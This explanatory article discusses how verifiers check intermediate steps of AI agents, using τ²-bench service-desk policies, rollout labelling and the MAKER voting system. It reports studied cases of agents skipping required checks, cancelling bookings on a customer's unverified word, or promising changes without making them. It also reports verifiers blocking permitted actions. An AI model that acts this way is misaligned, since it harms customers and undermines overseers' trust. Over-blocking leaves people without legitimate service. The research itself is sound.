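# Checking intermediate reasoning steps outside mathematics and code: why verifiers are scarce and how they are being built

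## What a process verifier is, and what mathematics and code supply

A process verifier checks the intermediate steps an AI system takes to reach a result, while an outcome verifier checks only the final answer or the final state of affairs. The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which generate text piece by piece, and the agents built on them. An agent can also call tools, which are software functions that do things like look up a customer's record or cancel an order. Some of those calls are hard to undo, so an error in the middle of a task can do harm even if the agent notices it later.

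Formal mathematics has very high-quality process verifiers and software has partial ones, but most other kinds of work have none ready-made. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft Research system that checks a model's work while it is in progress, treats this scarcity as a central obstacle.

A trace is the full record of one task: the model's written reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final answer. A step is a unit of the trace that a person or program can judge separately, such as one inference or one tool call. A process verifier works on partial traces, each of which is the trace up to a given step, so it can intervene before the task ends.

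The check may come from ordinary code, a proof checker, a trained model or a person. Code and proof checkers apply fixed instructions, so they always return the same verdict on the same input, and an engineer can trace a wrong verdict to a particular line. A trained model learns to judge from examples, and nobody can list in advance the cases it will get wrong. The usual trained form is the process reward model, which *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) defines as scoring each step of a trace individually, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score after the last step.

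A short piece of arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes:

1. The digit 6 appears in both the numerator and the denominator.
2. Cancel the two 6s, which leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

An outcome verifier with an answer key passes this solution because the answer is right, but a process verifier should reject step 2, which is invalid. The mistake is harmless if only this fraction matters. But a model that has learned to cancel digits will also turn 15/54 into 1/4, when the correct value is 5/18.

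### Proof checkers and answer keys

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, the author writes each mathematical statement and its justification in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference against the rules of the logic. The kernel would reject the digit-cancelling step because no rule permits it, so the author would have to supply a valid reason for the equality, for instance that 16 divides both numbers. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still judge whether that statement captures the intended question.

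However, much of the mathematics that language models produce is ordinary prose with formulas in it, which no kernel can check. For this material, researchers use large collections of problems with known answers, and a few lines of code compare a model's final answer with the known one. This checks only the outcome, but researchers found a way to derive step labels from it.

The method is rollout labelling. Take a partial trace that ends at the step in question, let a model continue from there to a final answer many times over, and count how many of the continuations (rollouts) match the key:

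step score = correct continuations ÷ continuations sampled

Setlur and colleagues use the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, whose solution is x = 1, y = 7. A good first step doubles the first equation and subtracts the second, which gives x = 1. A bad one asserts that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25, although the left side equals 73 at the true solution. In an invented sample, seven of eight continuations from the good step reach the correct answer, and two of eight from the bad step do. The steps therefore score 0.875 and 0.25, without anyone having to read them. With only eight samples per step, these estimates are rough, and the standard error on the lower score is about 0.15.

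Such a score estimates how likely a particular model is to finish correctly from a particular point, not whether the step is valid. In the same example, Setlur and colleagues describe a very capable model that continues from the bad step, writes that the previous implication looks wrong, and solves the system anyway. With that model doing the continuing, both steps get the same high score. A very weak model fails from every point, so the scores again hardly differ. Rollout labelling would also give the cancelled 6s a high score, because almost every continuation from "1/4" ends in 1/4. The method depends on bad steps tending to produce bad answers, which is often true in mathematics but much less so in work where the final result doesn't reflect how the agent got there.

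Human labels came first. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on the individual steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at about 800,000 step labels on some 75,000 solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits PRM800K with showing that explicit human judgements of steps can substantially improve the training of process reward models. The survey also calls such data resource-intensive and limited in scale. Few other fields have a dataset of this size.

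Math-Shepherd, by Wang and colleagues, labelled steps by rollouts instead of human judgment. It trained a process reward model to predict those labels, so that a single pass of the trained model could replace a batch of continuations at the time of use. It used the model's scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to reward steps while a model is in training. Later work mostly tried to make the labelling more efficient or more exact. OmegaPRM searches for the first error by divide and conquer. If continuations from the middle of a solution still succeed, the first error probably lies in the second half, so the search moves there and need not sample from every step. FOVER returns to formal tools and takes its step labels from Isabelle and from Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. FOVER still produces a trained model, so the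 formal guarantee covers the labels the model learned from but not the scores it gives.

### Compilers, type checkers and tests

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the grammar of the language. Bhat and colleagues give it as their example of a verifier that a domain supplies naturally. A type checker goes further and confirms that each operation receives the right kind of value, catching a line that adds a date to a customer's name, for example. Both can check a single file or function before the rest of the program exists. In that sense they are process verifiers, though only for certain properties of the parts.

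Compilers and type checkers don't establish whether a program does what its author wanted. For example, a function that should average a list of numbers but divides by the length of the list plus one still compiles and passes type checking. A test exposes the mistake by running the function on the list 2, 4 and comparing the result, 2, with the expected 3.

Tests are mostly outcome verifiers. They compare outputs with expected outputs for chosen inputs, so a function that only stores the right answers for those inputs will pass. Tests of single functions come closer to checking steps, but they still check only what each function returns. An agent that writes software also makes many decisions that do not appear in the compiled program, such as which file to read first or whether to delete a failing test.

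For these reasons, much of the step checking in code is learned, as it is in mathematics. CodePRM, a system covered in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, trains a process reward model on labels for the steps of a model's reasoning about code. It derives those labels from an automated search and the results of running the code. Mathematics and code therefore differ from other fields only in degree. They have some exact checks on steps, as well as easy, trustworthy checks on outcomes that people can use to produce more step labels. A customer service desk has fewer exact checks on steps, and its outcomes are weaker evidence of whether the steps were right.

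### A customer service desk as the test case

The customer service desk is τ²-bench, a benchmark that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built at Sierra as a successor to τ-bench. An agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a telephone company. It receives a written policy it must follow and tools that act on a database. Some tools only look up records, while others make state-changing calls, which alter records, such as bookings or cancellations.

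| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 | 114 (drawn from 2,285) |
| Agent's lookup tools | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent's state-changing tools | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Customer's own tools | none | none | 30 |

A second language model plays the customer from a short script. In one retail task, the customer wants to cancel an air purifier from his order. If the agent cannot do that, he wants to cancel the whole order and receive the refund on a gift card, and if that is also impossible, he wants to keep the order. In telecom, the simulated customer has tools too, and can switch off airplane mode or reseat a SIM card when the agent asks. Telecom also has a variant without a customer, usually called solo mode, in which the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls every tool itself.

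The benchmark scores the agent after the conversation ends. Depending on the task, it compares the final database with the expected one, runs assertions on the final state (such as whether the phone is connected), checks that the agent told the customer certain facts, or tests a plain-language statement against the conversation. It can also look for the expected tool calls in the trace. That check is the closest to process verification, but it shows only whether the required calls occurred, and an agent can make all of them and still break a rule. For telecom, Barres and colleagues used only the assertions.

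The main measure is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k repeated trials. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Three successes in four trials give a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 0.5 (3/6) and a pass^4 of zero. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. This strict measure suits a service desk, where an agent that usually succeeds still fails some customers.

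When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. In 2026, Sierra wrote that frontier models routinely exceed 80% in all these domains, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* entry lists the benchmark as saturated. Sierra has since added a harder banking domain and, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks, so scores from before and after March 2026 are not strictly comparable. Errors by the simulated customers also add some noise to the scores. In the original release, human reviewers found errors serious enough to prevent success at a rate of 12% in retail, 13% in airline and 6% in telecom.

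τ²-bench is still useful for studying process verifiers because it combines a realistic written policy with traces that may or may not obey it. High final scores don't mean that every step was correct, either. Fan and colleagues had human experts label every agent step in 250 τ²-bench traces, and in the 126 that the benchmark counted as successful, 8.0% of the steps were incorrect. These errors are like the cancelled 6s, except that a wrong step here may have moved somebody's money.

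### One rule, and the ways to get it wrong

A rule is a single requirement of a policy. At any point, a partial trace satisfies the rule, violates it or leaves it undecided. The running example is a rule from the retail policy that when a customer cancels an order, the refund must go only to the original payment method.

Bhat and colleagues turn this rule into a small piece of code. Before the agent's cancellation call goes through, the code compares the account that is to receive the refund with the account that paid for the order. If they match, the call proceeds. If they differ, the code stops the call and returns a message explaining the problem. If the payment source is not yet known, the rule remains undecided. Their illustration uses a simplified call that names the refund account; the benchmark's own tool is cancel_pending_order. The comparison is trivial, but recovering the verifier's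 inputs from the trace, which is called state extraction, takes more care.

A false pass occurs when the verifier accepts a step that breaks a rule. Say a customer paid by credit card but tells the agent that he used a gift card, and wants the refund there. If state extraction takes the payment method from his claim instead of the order record, it matches the refund destination, so the comparison succeeds and the money goes to the wrong place even though the code has no bug.

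A false block is the opposite error, in which the verifier stops a step that the rules permit. The retail policy treats returns differently from cancellations. A customer who returns a delivered order may receive the refund on the original payment method or on an existing gift card. A programmer who read only the paragraph on cancellations and applied the check to every refund would block valid returns.

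Coverage is the share of a policy's rules that some verifier checks. The retail policy has many rules besides the refund rule. The agent must confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. It must get an explicit yes before changing the database, and it may cancel an order only if the customer no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake. If a team counted 25 rules in such a policy and wrote a flawless check for the refund rule alone, coverage would be 4%. An agent that canceled an order without confirming the customer's identity or getting a yes would still pass if it refunded the correct credit card.

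## Why such verifiers are rare in other domains

The refund rule is unusually easy to check because it concerns a single call and one database record is enough to check it against. Many other rules lack at least one of these properties, and a lot of professional work lacks both. Some obstacles mainly make it harder to write checks as code, while others mainly make the step labels used to train a process reward model less reliable. A domain can therefore suit one kind of verifier and not the other.

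### Steps have no fixed form

A formal proof language defines what counts as a step, but free-form reasoning has no such units. Suppose an airline agent is deciding whether it can cancel a booking. It writes that the 24-hour rule would allow this if the customer booked last night, sees from the record that they booked on Monday, and moves on to whether travel insurance covers the customer's reason. A verifier that treats the first remark as a conclusion will object to a hypothesis the agent dropped one line later. Waiting until the reasoning ends avoids that mistake, but by then the agent may already have acted. Bhat and colleagues point out that hypotheses and backtracking make steps hard to identify, so their system relies on surface markers such as blank lines, phrases like "But wait", and tool calls.

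Tool calls have clear boundaries, but an agent can break a rule without making a call. In telecom troubleshooting, the agent asks the customer to change a setting, waits for the answer and then asks for another test. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that such a sequence may contain no state-changing call by the agent, so a verifier that runs only before those calls never runs. The error can also be a missing call. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a recurring fault in which OpenAI's GPT-5 obtains the customer's confirmation and promises to make the change, but never issues the call.

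Exploratory steps are also hard to label, because an agent that looks in the wrong place for a reservation has done nothing wrong but hasn't made progress either. Fan and colleagues therefore gave their annotators three labels, including a neutral one for cases such as a valid web address that returns an error page. They also counted every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or turns to an unrelated subtask. Even with these rules, two trained annotators gave the same label to only 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.767. That is good agreement for human judgement, but a proof checker returns the same result every time it checks the same proof.

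### The facts lie outside the step

A call that books a flight lists the flights, the passengers and the payment method, but not whether the customer agreed to the booking. To find out how common this problem is, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, extracted 43 separate requirements by hand from the 167 lines of the τ²-bench airline policy, leaving out sentences that only give information. They classed a requirement as argument-level if a program could check it from the contents of the state-changing call plus fixed computation, such as arithmetic. They classed it as process-level, or procedural, if the check also needed the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup.

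The limit of five passengers per reservation is argument-level, because a program can count the names in the call. The requirement to get an explicit yes before any change is procedural. So is the ban on changing the flights of a basic economy reservation, because checking it requires looking up the fare class. By this count, 29 of the 43 requirements (67.4%) are procedural. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang and colleagues repeated the classification for the other two domains and marked the requirements that also impose an order, such as confirming that a bill has been paid before telling the customer so.

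| Domain | Requirements | Checkable from the call alone | Procedural | Procedural and order-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 43 | 14 | 29 | 2 |
| Retail | 28 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Telecom | 50 | 1 | 49 | 27 |

Retail scores zero partly because of how its tools work. An airline booking call contains the whole reservation, but a retail call contains mostly identifiers, so even checking whether a gift card covers the price requires a lookup. The procedural share therefore depends on the tools as well as the policy.

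It also overstates how much code cannot check. According to the labels in the airline catalogue, 10 of the 29 procedural requirements need only a lookup, which a program with database access can perform. The other 19, or 44% of all requirements in the policy, depend at least partly on what somebody said. A high count favours Kang and colleagues because they built a verifier that reads the conversation. However, they published the full list, and reclassifying their three borderline requirements still leaves 60.5% procedural.

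They also give a short proof that a verifier which receives only the call must make mistakes. Let p be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given everything that came before it. If the verifier doesn't receive the history, it has to give the same score to every identical call, and its lowest possible average squared error exceeds that of a fully informed verifier by exactly

extra error = average variance of p among histories that lead to the same call

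Suppose 90% of identical booking calls follow an explicit yes and 10% do not. A verifier that sees the conversation can be right every time. Without the conversation, the best it can do is score every call 0.9, which gives an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If it has to pass or block, it either lets through all the unauthorised bookings or stops all the legitimate ones. A better model or program would not help, because the input does not show whether the booking was authorised.

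An experiment by Kang and colleagues supports this. They gave a GPT 5.4 verifier the policy and the earlier tool calls with their results, but not the conversation. On airline tasks where the agent should make a permitted change, none of 104 runs succeeded. When the verifier also had the conversation, 26% succeeded. Without a verifier, the agent succeeded in 43%, so the verifier still prevented many legitimate changes even when it had the relevant facts.

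Some rules apply to several steps together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), which covers regulated work such as insurance underwriting, describes workflows that violate a policy even though every component works and every individual check passes. One category is the cumulative sum violation. Suppose a customer service policy allows $100 of goodwill credit per customer per month, and an agent gives one customer $40 three times in a month. Each credit is under the limit, but the third brings the total to $120, and only a verifier that keeps a running total will stop it.

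### The rules leave room for argument

Under the telecom policy, the agent must try its best to resolve a problem before transferring the customer to a human. A programmer could require three attempts, but that number appears nowhere in the policy. Bhat and colleagues mention similar cases, such as instructions to respond as soon as possible or to prioritise customer satisfaction. They also found that strictly enforcing a vague rule can block safe actions. AgentSafetyBench, a benchmark of risky tool use, lists calling tools before obtaining the necessary information as a failure. The researchers' generated checks used a cautious interpretation of "necessary", and the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

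A policy can also omit conditions that the organisation expects agents to meet, as Bhat and colleagues found in telecom. Two of its rules may conflict, so that a programmer has to choose one, perhaps without noticing. Some standards are never written down, and Cao and colleagues concede that their method cannot cover experts' tacit norms. For example, an experienced agent may know that a customer who says "fine, whatever" hasn't really agreed to a $200 charge.

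Readers can disagree about whether even a plain sentence is a rule. Bhat and colleagues treat the retail policy's sentence about where refunds go as a requirement, but *PolicyGuide* does not include it among its 28 retail requirements. Kang and colleagues excluded descriptive sentences and had already set aside a similar statement in the airline policy. Both readings are defensible, since the sentence may instruct the agent or merely describe the payment system. However, the two teams would calculate different coverage for the same policy and the same set of checks.

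### A good outcome can hide a bad step

Outcome verifiers are much easier to build than process verifiers, but it is hard to infer the quality of the steps from the result. A single score for a long trace does not show which step was responsible for it, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) discusses as the credit-assignment problem. The difficulty is greater in policy work, because a breach may not affect the outcome at all.

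*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel a flight and says he booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent should look up the reservation, but it takes the customer's word and cancels. The customer was telling the truth, so the final database is exactly what the benchmark expects. The paper calls this a near miss. In another example, a patient making a clinic appointment mentions that she is a Gold member, and nearly all the agents work out the price without checking her membership, so anyone could get the discount by making the same claim.

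Rollout labelling rewards this kind of luck. An invented example compares two partial traces of the flight task, one ending with the reservation lookup and the other with the cancellation made on the customer's word, with eight continuations sampled from each. After the unchecked cancellation, little can still go wrong, and all eight continuations end in the expected state, so that step scores 1.0. After the lookup, the agent still has to read the date correctly, get a yes and make the call. One of the eight continuations fails, so the lookup scores 0.875. A process reward model trained on these scores would learn to prefer the step that broke the rule, and sampling more continuations would make the scores more precise without correcting the ranking.

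Adding customers who get the date wrong helps if there are enough of them. Suppose an unchecked cancellation for such a customer always produces the wrong final state, while the careful path still succeeds seven times in eight. If a share x of customers are mistaken, the unchecked step scores 1 − x on average, which is below the careful path's 0.875 only when more than one customer in eight is wrong. Ordinary service records may contain far fewer, so training-set designers would have to add such cases deliberately for every check they care about.

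To measure how often near misses occur, Rabinovich and colleagues replay finished traces. At each state-changing call, their program runs code that checks the call against the relevant part of the policy. When that code needs to look something up, the program searches the earlier trace for a lookup that gives the same information. If there is none, the agent acted without the facts the policy required. The team tested six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 runs per model. Among runs with a state-changing call, 8% to 17% skipped a required check but still reached the right final state. These made up 4% to 8.5% of all runs.

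These figures depend on the quality of the search. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced those labels exactly, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex put the rate at 17% to 20%, mostly because of false alarms. The main results use Claude Sonnet 4's code. The lookup agents skipped most often was flight status, which is one of two tools the team added to the benchmark, so the rates may not be exactly the same on the standard tasks.

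Broader definitions give much higher rates. For *PolicyGuide*, two authors independently listed the checks each telecom task requires and their required order. In its successful runs without a verifier, GPT 5.4 satisfied 86% of the individual checks, but it satisfied all of them in only 35% of those runs. Cao and colleagues also count false statements about policy or data, unanswered questions and ignored preferences. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) includes breaches of message format, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

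| Source | What counts as a hidden violation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | State-changing call without a required lookup (airline) | 8–17% of runs with such calls |
| Cao and colleagues | Breach of policy, false statement, or neglected question or preference (retail and airline) | 27–78% of successful runs |
| Kang and colleagues | Any required check missed or out of order (telecom) | 65% of successful runs |
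| *Willful Disobedience* | Any procedural violation, including message format | 83% of successful runs (48 of 58) |

The lowest range best estimates how often agents act without facts they needed, because it uses the narrowest definition. The 83% figure is a poor measure of harm, since it counts a formatting breach the same as an unauthorised refund. Under any of these definitions, though, training labels based on successful outcomes would mark many bad steps as correct.

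### Nobody can replay the real world

Fan and colleagues contrast mistakes in algebra, which a model can go back and correct, with mistakes in tool use, where an agent may already have sent the wrong email or deleted an essential file. A verifier for state-changing calls has to judge each call before it runs, when the evidence may still be incomplete, and it cannot test whether a doubtful call is harmful by letting the agent try it.

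The same fact limits rollout labelling. The τ²-bench traces in Fan and colleagues' sample contain about 14 agent steps on average, so running eight continuations from each step would mean more than 110 partial conversations per trace. This is possible on the benchmark with enough computing power, because the database and the simulated customer can both be reset. At a real service desk, the same customer would have to repeat the same conversation a hundred times, and the company would have to reverse any refunds in between. A simulation avoids this but introduces other errors. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

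Dwarkesh Patel, an AI commentator and interviewer, makes a broader version of this argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asks why models improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites than at coding, although it is easy to verify whether an online order went through. He answers that a domain must also be "grindable", so that many copies of a model can practise in parallel on a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A thousand coding agents can each receive an identical copy of a repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitations of popular sites, which takes a lot of labour, though Patel expects AI to take over that work. He sees no similar solution for winning court cases or building a business, where the result may take years and nobody can rerun events with one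 decision changed.

This explanation is Patel's commentary, not a measured result, and he lists other possible causes, including a shortage of training data that combines text and images. His argument is also about practice, so it applies much more to learned verifiers and rollout labels than to written checks. The comparison of two payment methods, for example, works the first time, even if the refund is rare or irreversible.

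### Every domain needs its own verifier

The refund check doesn't help a telecom agent, who needs to know whether a bill is overdue before requesting payment and whether the line is active again afterwards. A Lean kernel, by contrast, uses the same small set of logical rules to check proofs in both number theory and geometry. Pan and colleagues write that rewards based on verifiable ground truth have limited generality and that human labels on steps are expensive. Bhat and colleagues write that process reward models don't exist for the vast majority of real tasks, and that each new one requires training.

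Step labels are expensive mainly because they take the time of people who understand the work. Fan and colleagues hired annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, then trained and tested them. Two annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps, making about 17,000 judgements, and then settled their disagreements through discussion. They could also consult official solutions and labels from three models, because pilot work had shown that the harder tasks were ambiguous. The resulting dataset covers four benchmarks and is about a hundredth the size of PRM800K. A hospital or an insurer would need clinicians or underwriters instead of computer science graduates, and would have to revise the labels whenever the policy changed.

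### Could a general model judge steps anywhere?

A strong language model can read an unfamiliar policy and a conversation, then judge whether the agent obtained consent. If it does this reliably, nobody needs to build a separate verifier for each domain, and verifiers are largely no longer scarce. The leading AI laboratories are similarly betting that training on enough verifiable tasks will produce skills that carry over to tasks nobody can verify, though Patel, who describes this bet, doesn't share their confidence. Judging somebody else's steps could be one of those skills.

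Cao and colleagues inspected by hand all 131 cases where GPT-5 flagged violations in successful airline runs, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. *PolicyGuard* uses a language model as the verifier, with a checklist that another model wrote from the policy. With this verifier, agents from three companies passed all 24 airline benchmark tasks in which the agent should refuse a forbidden request, in all four trials.

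But confirming the judge's alarms does not reveal the violations it missed, and Fan and colleagues found that models tend to call steps correct. The telecom results are also less encouraging. Without a verifier, 17.5% of GPT 5.4's runs both succeeded and met every procedural requirement. With *PolicyGuard*'s verifier, which runs only before state-changing calls, the figure was 13.1%. *PolicyGuide* raised it to 56.2% by running the verifier at every customer turn and giving it a map of the telecom procedure. The map itself helped, since on 40 telecom tasks a verifier with the same schedule reached a pass^4 of 67.5% with the map and 35% with only the raw policy. GPT 5.4 produced the map, and the researchers checked it without editing it. In this domain a general judge needed a specialised aid, but a general model could produce that aid, so people who know the work only had to review it.

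Settling the dispute would require a test on traces from several domains that have no public benchmark, rather than more benchmark scores of this kind. The traces should include many with correct outcomes but hidden violations. Experts in each domain would label the steps without knowing the outcome, and researchers would compare a general model, given only the written policy and the trace, with a verifier built for that domain. The researchers would report false passes and false blocks separately for each rule. If the general model agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, the case for building separate verifiers would be weak. Models newer than GPT 5.4 may already come closer to that standard. But even a perfect judge could not recover a fact missing from the trace or decide what a vague rule ought to mean.

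### Questions to ask about a domain

Anyone who wants to know which of these obstacles apply to their work can start with about twenty real traces, the written policy and two people who know the job.

- **Do the two people mark the same steps as wrong?** They should work separately. Frequent disagreement means that a verifier has no stable target yet, whether it is code or a model.
- **What would a checker need to have in front of it for each rule?** The answer may be the call alone, a database record, the conversation, or a running total from earlier sessions. Rules that need only the call or a record are the best candidates for code.
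- **Which rules would two experienced colleagues apply differently to the same case?** The owner of the policy has to settle these before anyone automates them.
- **How many successful cases skipped a required check?** If the audit finds more than a few, successful outcomes will give misleading step labels.
- **Would the result have been different if the customer had lied?** Where it would, the test set needs customers who lie.
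- **Can the same case run a hundred times from the same starting point?** This has to include the people involved as well as the software. If it can't, rollout labelling is out of reach, although written checks may still work.
- **How soon does anyone learn whether a decision was right?** A refund error may surface within days, but an underwriting error can take years.
- **Who will update the checks when the policy changes?** If no one has the time, the checks will go on enforcing last year's rules.

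## Breaking a task into steps that can be checked

Free-form reasoning has no fixed steps, so the builder of a process verifier has to define some. One option is to split the task in advance, so that each call to the model produces one small result in a known form. The other is to let the model reason freely and extract the values the verifier needs from the trace while the model is still writing. Splitting gives cleaner steps, but someone must know them beforehand. Extraction works with any order of reasoning but adds the risk of misreading the trace.

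### Splitting the task in advance

Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system that split a task into steps. It prompts a model for several possible next steps, then prompts it again to rate the position each would lead to. A search program keeps the best few positions and repeats the process. In the Game of 24, for example, the player must combine four numbers to make 24, and each step is one arithmetic operation. From 4, 4, 6 and 8, the model might add 4 and 8, which leaves 4, 6 and 12. It can then subtract 4 from 6 to get 2, and multiply 2 by 12. If the ratings are good, the search drops hopeless positions before using much computation on them.

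Exploring the branches takes much more computation, though. Bhat and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts with the open model Qwen3-30B on seven sets of puzzles and programming tasks, keeping two positions at each of eight levels. It used about 7 to 18 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single ordinary attempt. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points on Maze, which asks about paths through a grid, but fell from 95.5% to 17.2% on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles. They tried only one setting, and eight levels may be too few for a puzzle that needs many deductions, so a better-tuned search might do well. A more basic weakness is that the same model proposes and rates the steps, so a misconception can affect both.

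### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

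Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes on to the next call. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

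Even a reliable model will fail at such a task without some way to correct errors. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and for a million steps it is practically zero. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each step and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the probability that a single sample is right, and suppose that all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case. For p above 0.5, the vote then picks the right answer with probability

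1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1, and each additional vote in the lead multiplies those odds by 99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that one step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in about 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in about 96 million | 99% |

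The necessary lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the run, k = 3 was enough because OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini made errors at a rate closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

A lead of three requires at least three samples per step, so the run took more than three million model calls. Most steps needed only three samples. Larger pieces would have cost more, because two samples agree only if their whole sequences of moves match. By the researchers' cost formula, with p = 0.99 and the same k, pieces of 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much as single steps, and pieces of 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as much.

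MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were often a sign of confused, circular reasoning. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, where voting can choose a wrong answer.

None of this checks a move against the rules of the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do that, and could also solve the whole puzzle, but they wanted to measure how reliably models carry out instructions. Voting treats agreement among samples as evidence that an answer is right. That makes it attractive for tasks that have no written check, but only if the assumptions behind the formula hold there too.

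### Where the assumptions fail in policy work

The Hanoi prompt supplies the strategy, and every step has the same form. At a service desk, someone or something has to work out the steps during the conversation, because a customer who asks to cancel one order may then ask about a refund on another. If the plan is wrong, carrying out its steps correctly won't fix it. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a search system given a question about an earl's paternal grandmother. A weak planning model generates a query for the earl's mother instead of his father, so the system follows the wrong side of the family even though the model that runs the searches has made no mistake.

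Meyerson and colleagues began to address this problem with a version in which some models propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it solved about 95% of multiplications of two six-digit numbers. But there may be no well-known way to split a policy with exceptions and missing conditions, as there is for multiplication.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is plausible for Hanoi because the moves are about equally easy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on a variant of the puzzle fit a model in which small random errors accumulate. But even in the million-step run, one move took 18 votes. Some samples read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so they tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2.

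In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where such steps are common enough to make voting fail. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of pieces have to swap places along a row. Most moves were easy for OpenAI's o4-mini, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. On those moves, voting lowers the chance of getting the right answer. If p is 0.4, the formula puts that chance at 23% for k = 3 and less than 2% for k = 10.

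With 12 pieces in each block, voting on single moves solved the puzzle in 16% of runs. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model write eight moves at a time whenever the votes disagreed, and combined the predictions from neighbouring positions. This raised the success rate to 56%. Looking ahead can expose a bad move by the trouble it causes later, evidence that a model given only one step lacks. The hard moves also differed between models, so voting across different models might help more than adding votes from the same one.

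Customer service shows a similar pattern, at least for whole tasks. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, GPT 5.4 without a verifier succeeded in 38.4% of its telecom attempts. If every task had that chance of success, the agent would succeed in all four trials on only 2.2% of tasks, but it did so on 19.3%. Some tasks must therefore be much easier for it than others, and on the hard ones, additional samples would often repeat the same failure.

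Errors can also spread from one step to the next. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied value-added tax, where the steps are known and the rules are exact. The experiment used 40 artificial cross-border sales, each requiring five decisions, such as the product's category, which country's tax applies and whether the buyer or the seller accounts for it. Santos divided these decisions among one to five workers, each a separate model call, and kept the tools and checks the same.

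One worker got 72% of the cases right and five workers got 77%, while two intermediate arrangements both reached 83%. Their lead over five workers fell short of the standard Santos had set in advance, so the best number of workers remains uncertain. Planting a made-up result in the correct format in one worker's output had a clearer effect. Accuracy fell under every arrangement, and it fell most where the work was most finely divided. A worker with a narrow task has little reason to question its input, and voting on its step would only confirm that the step follows from that input, even when the input is false.

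Finally, voting needs agreement on what the right move is. In Hanoi, only one move at each step follows the strategy, so a program can count identical answers. A retail agent can correctly confirm a customer's identity by asking for an email address, or for a name and zip code. Each request can be worded in many ways, so another model would have to decide which answers count as the same. A vague rule creates a worse problem, because every sample might treat "fine, whatever" as consent to a $200 charge, and the charge may still be unauthorised despite the unanimous vote.

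### A map of the policy

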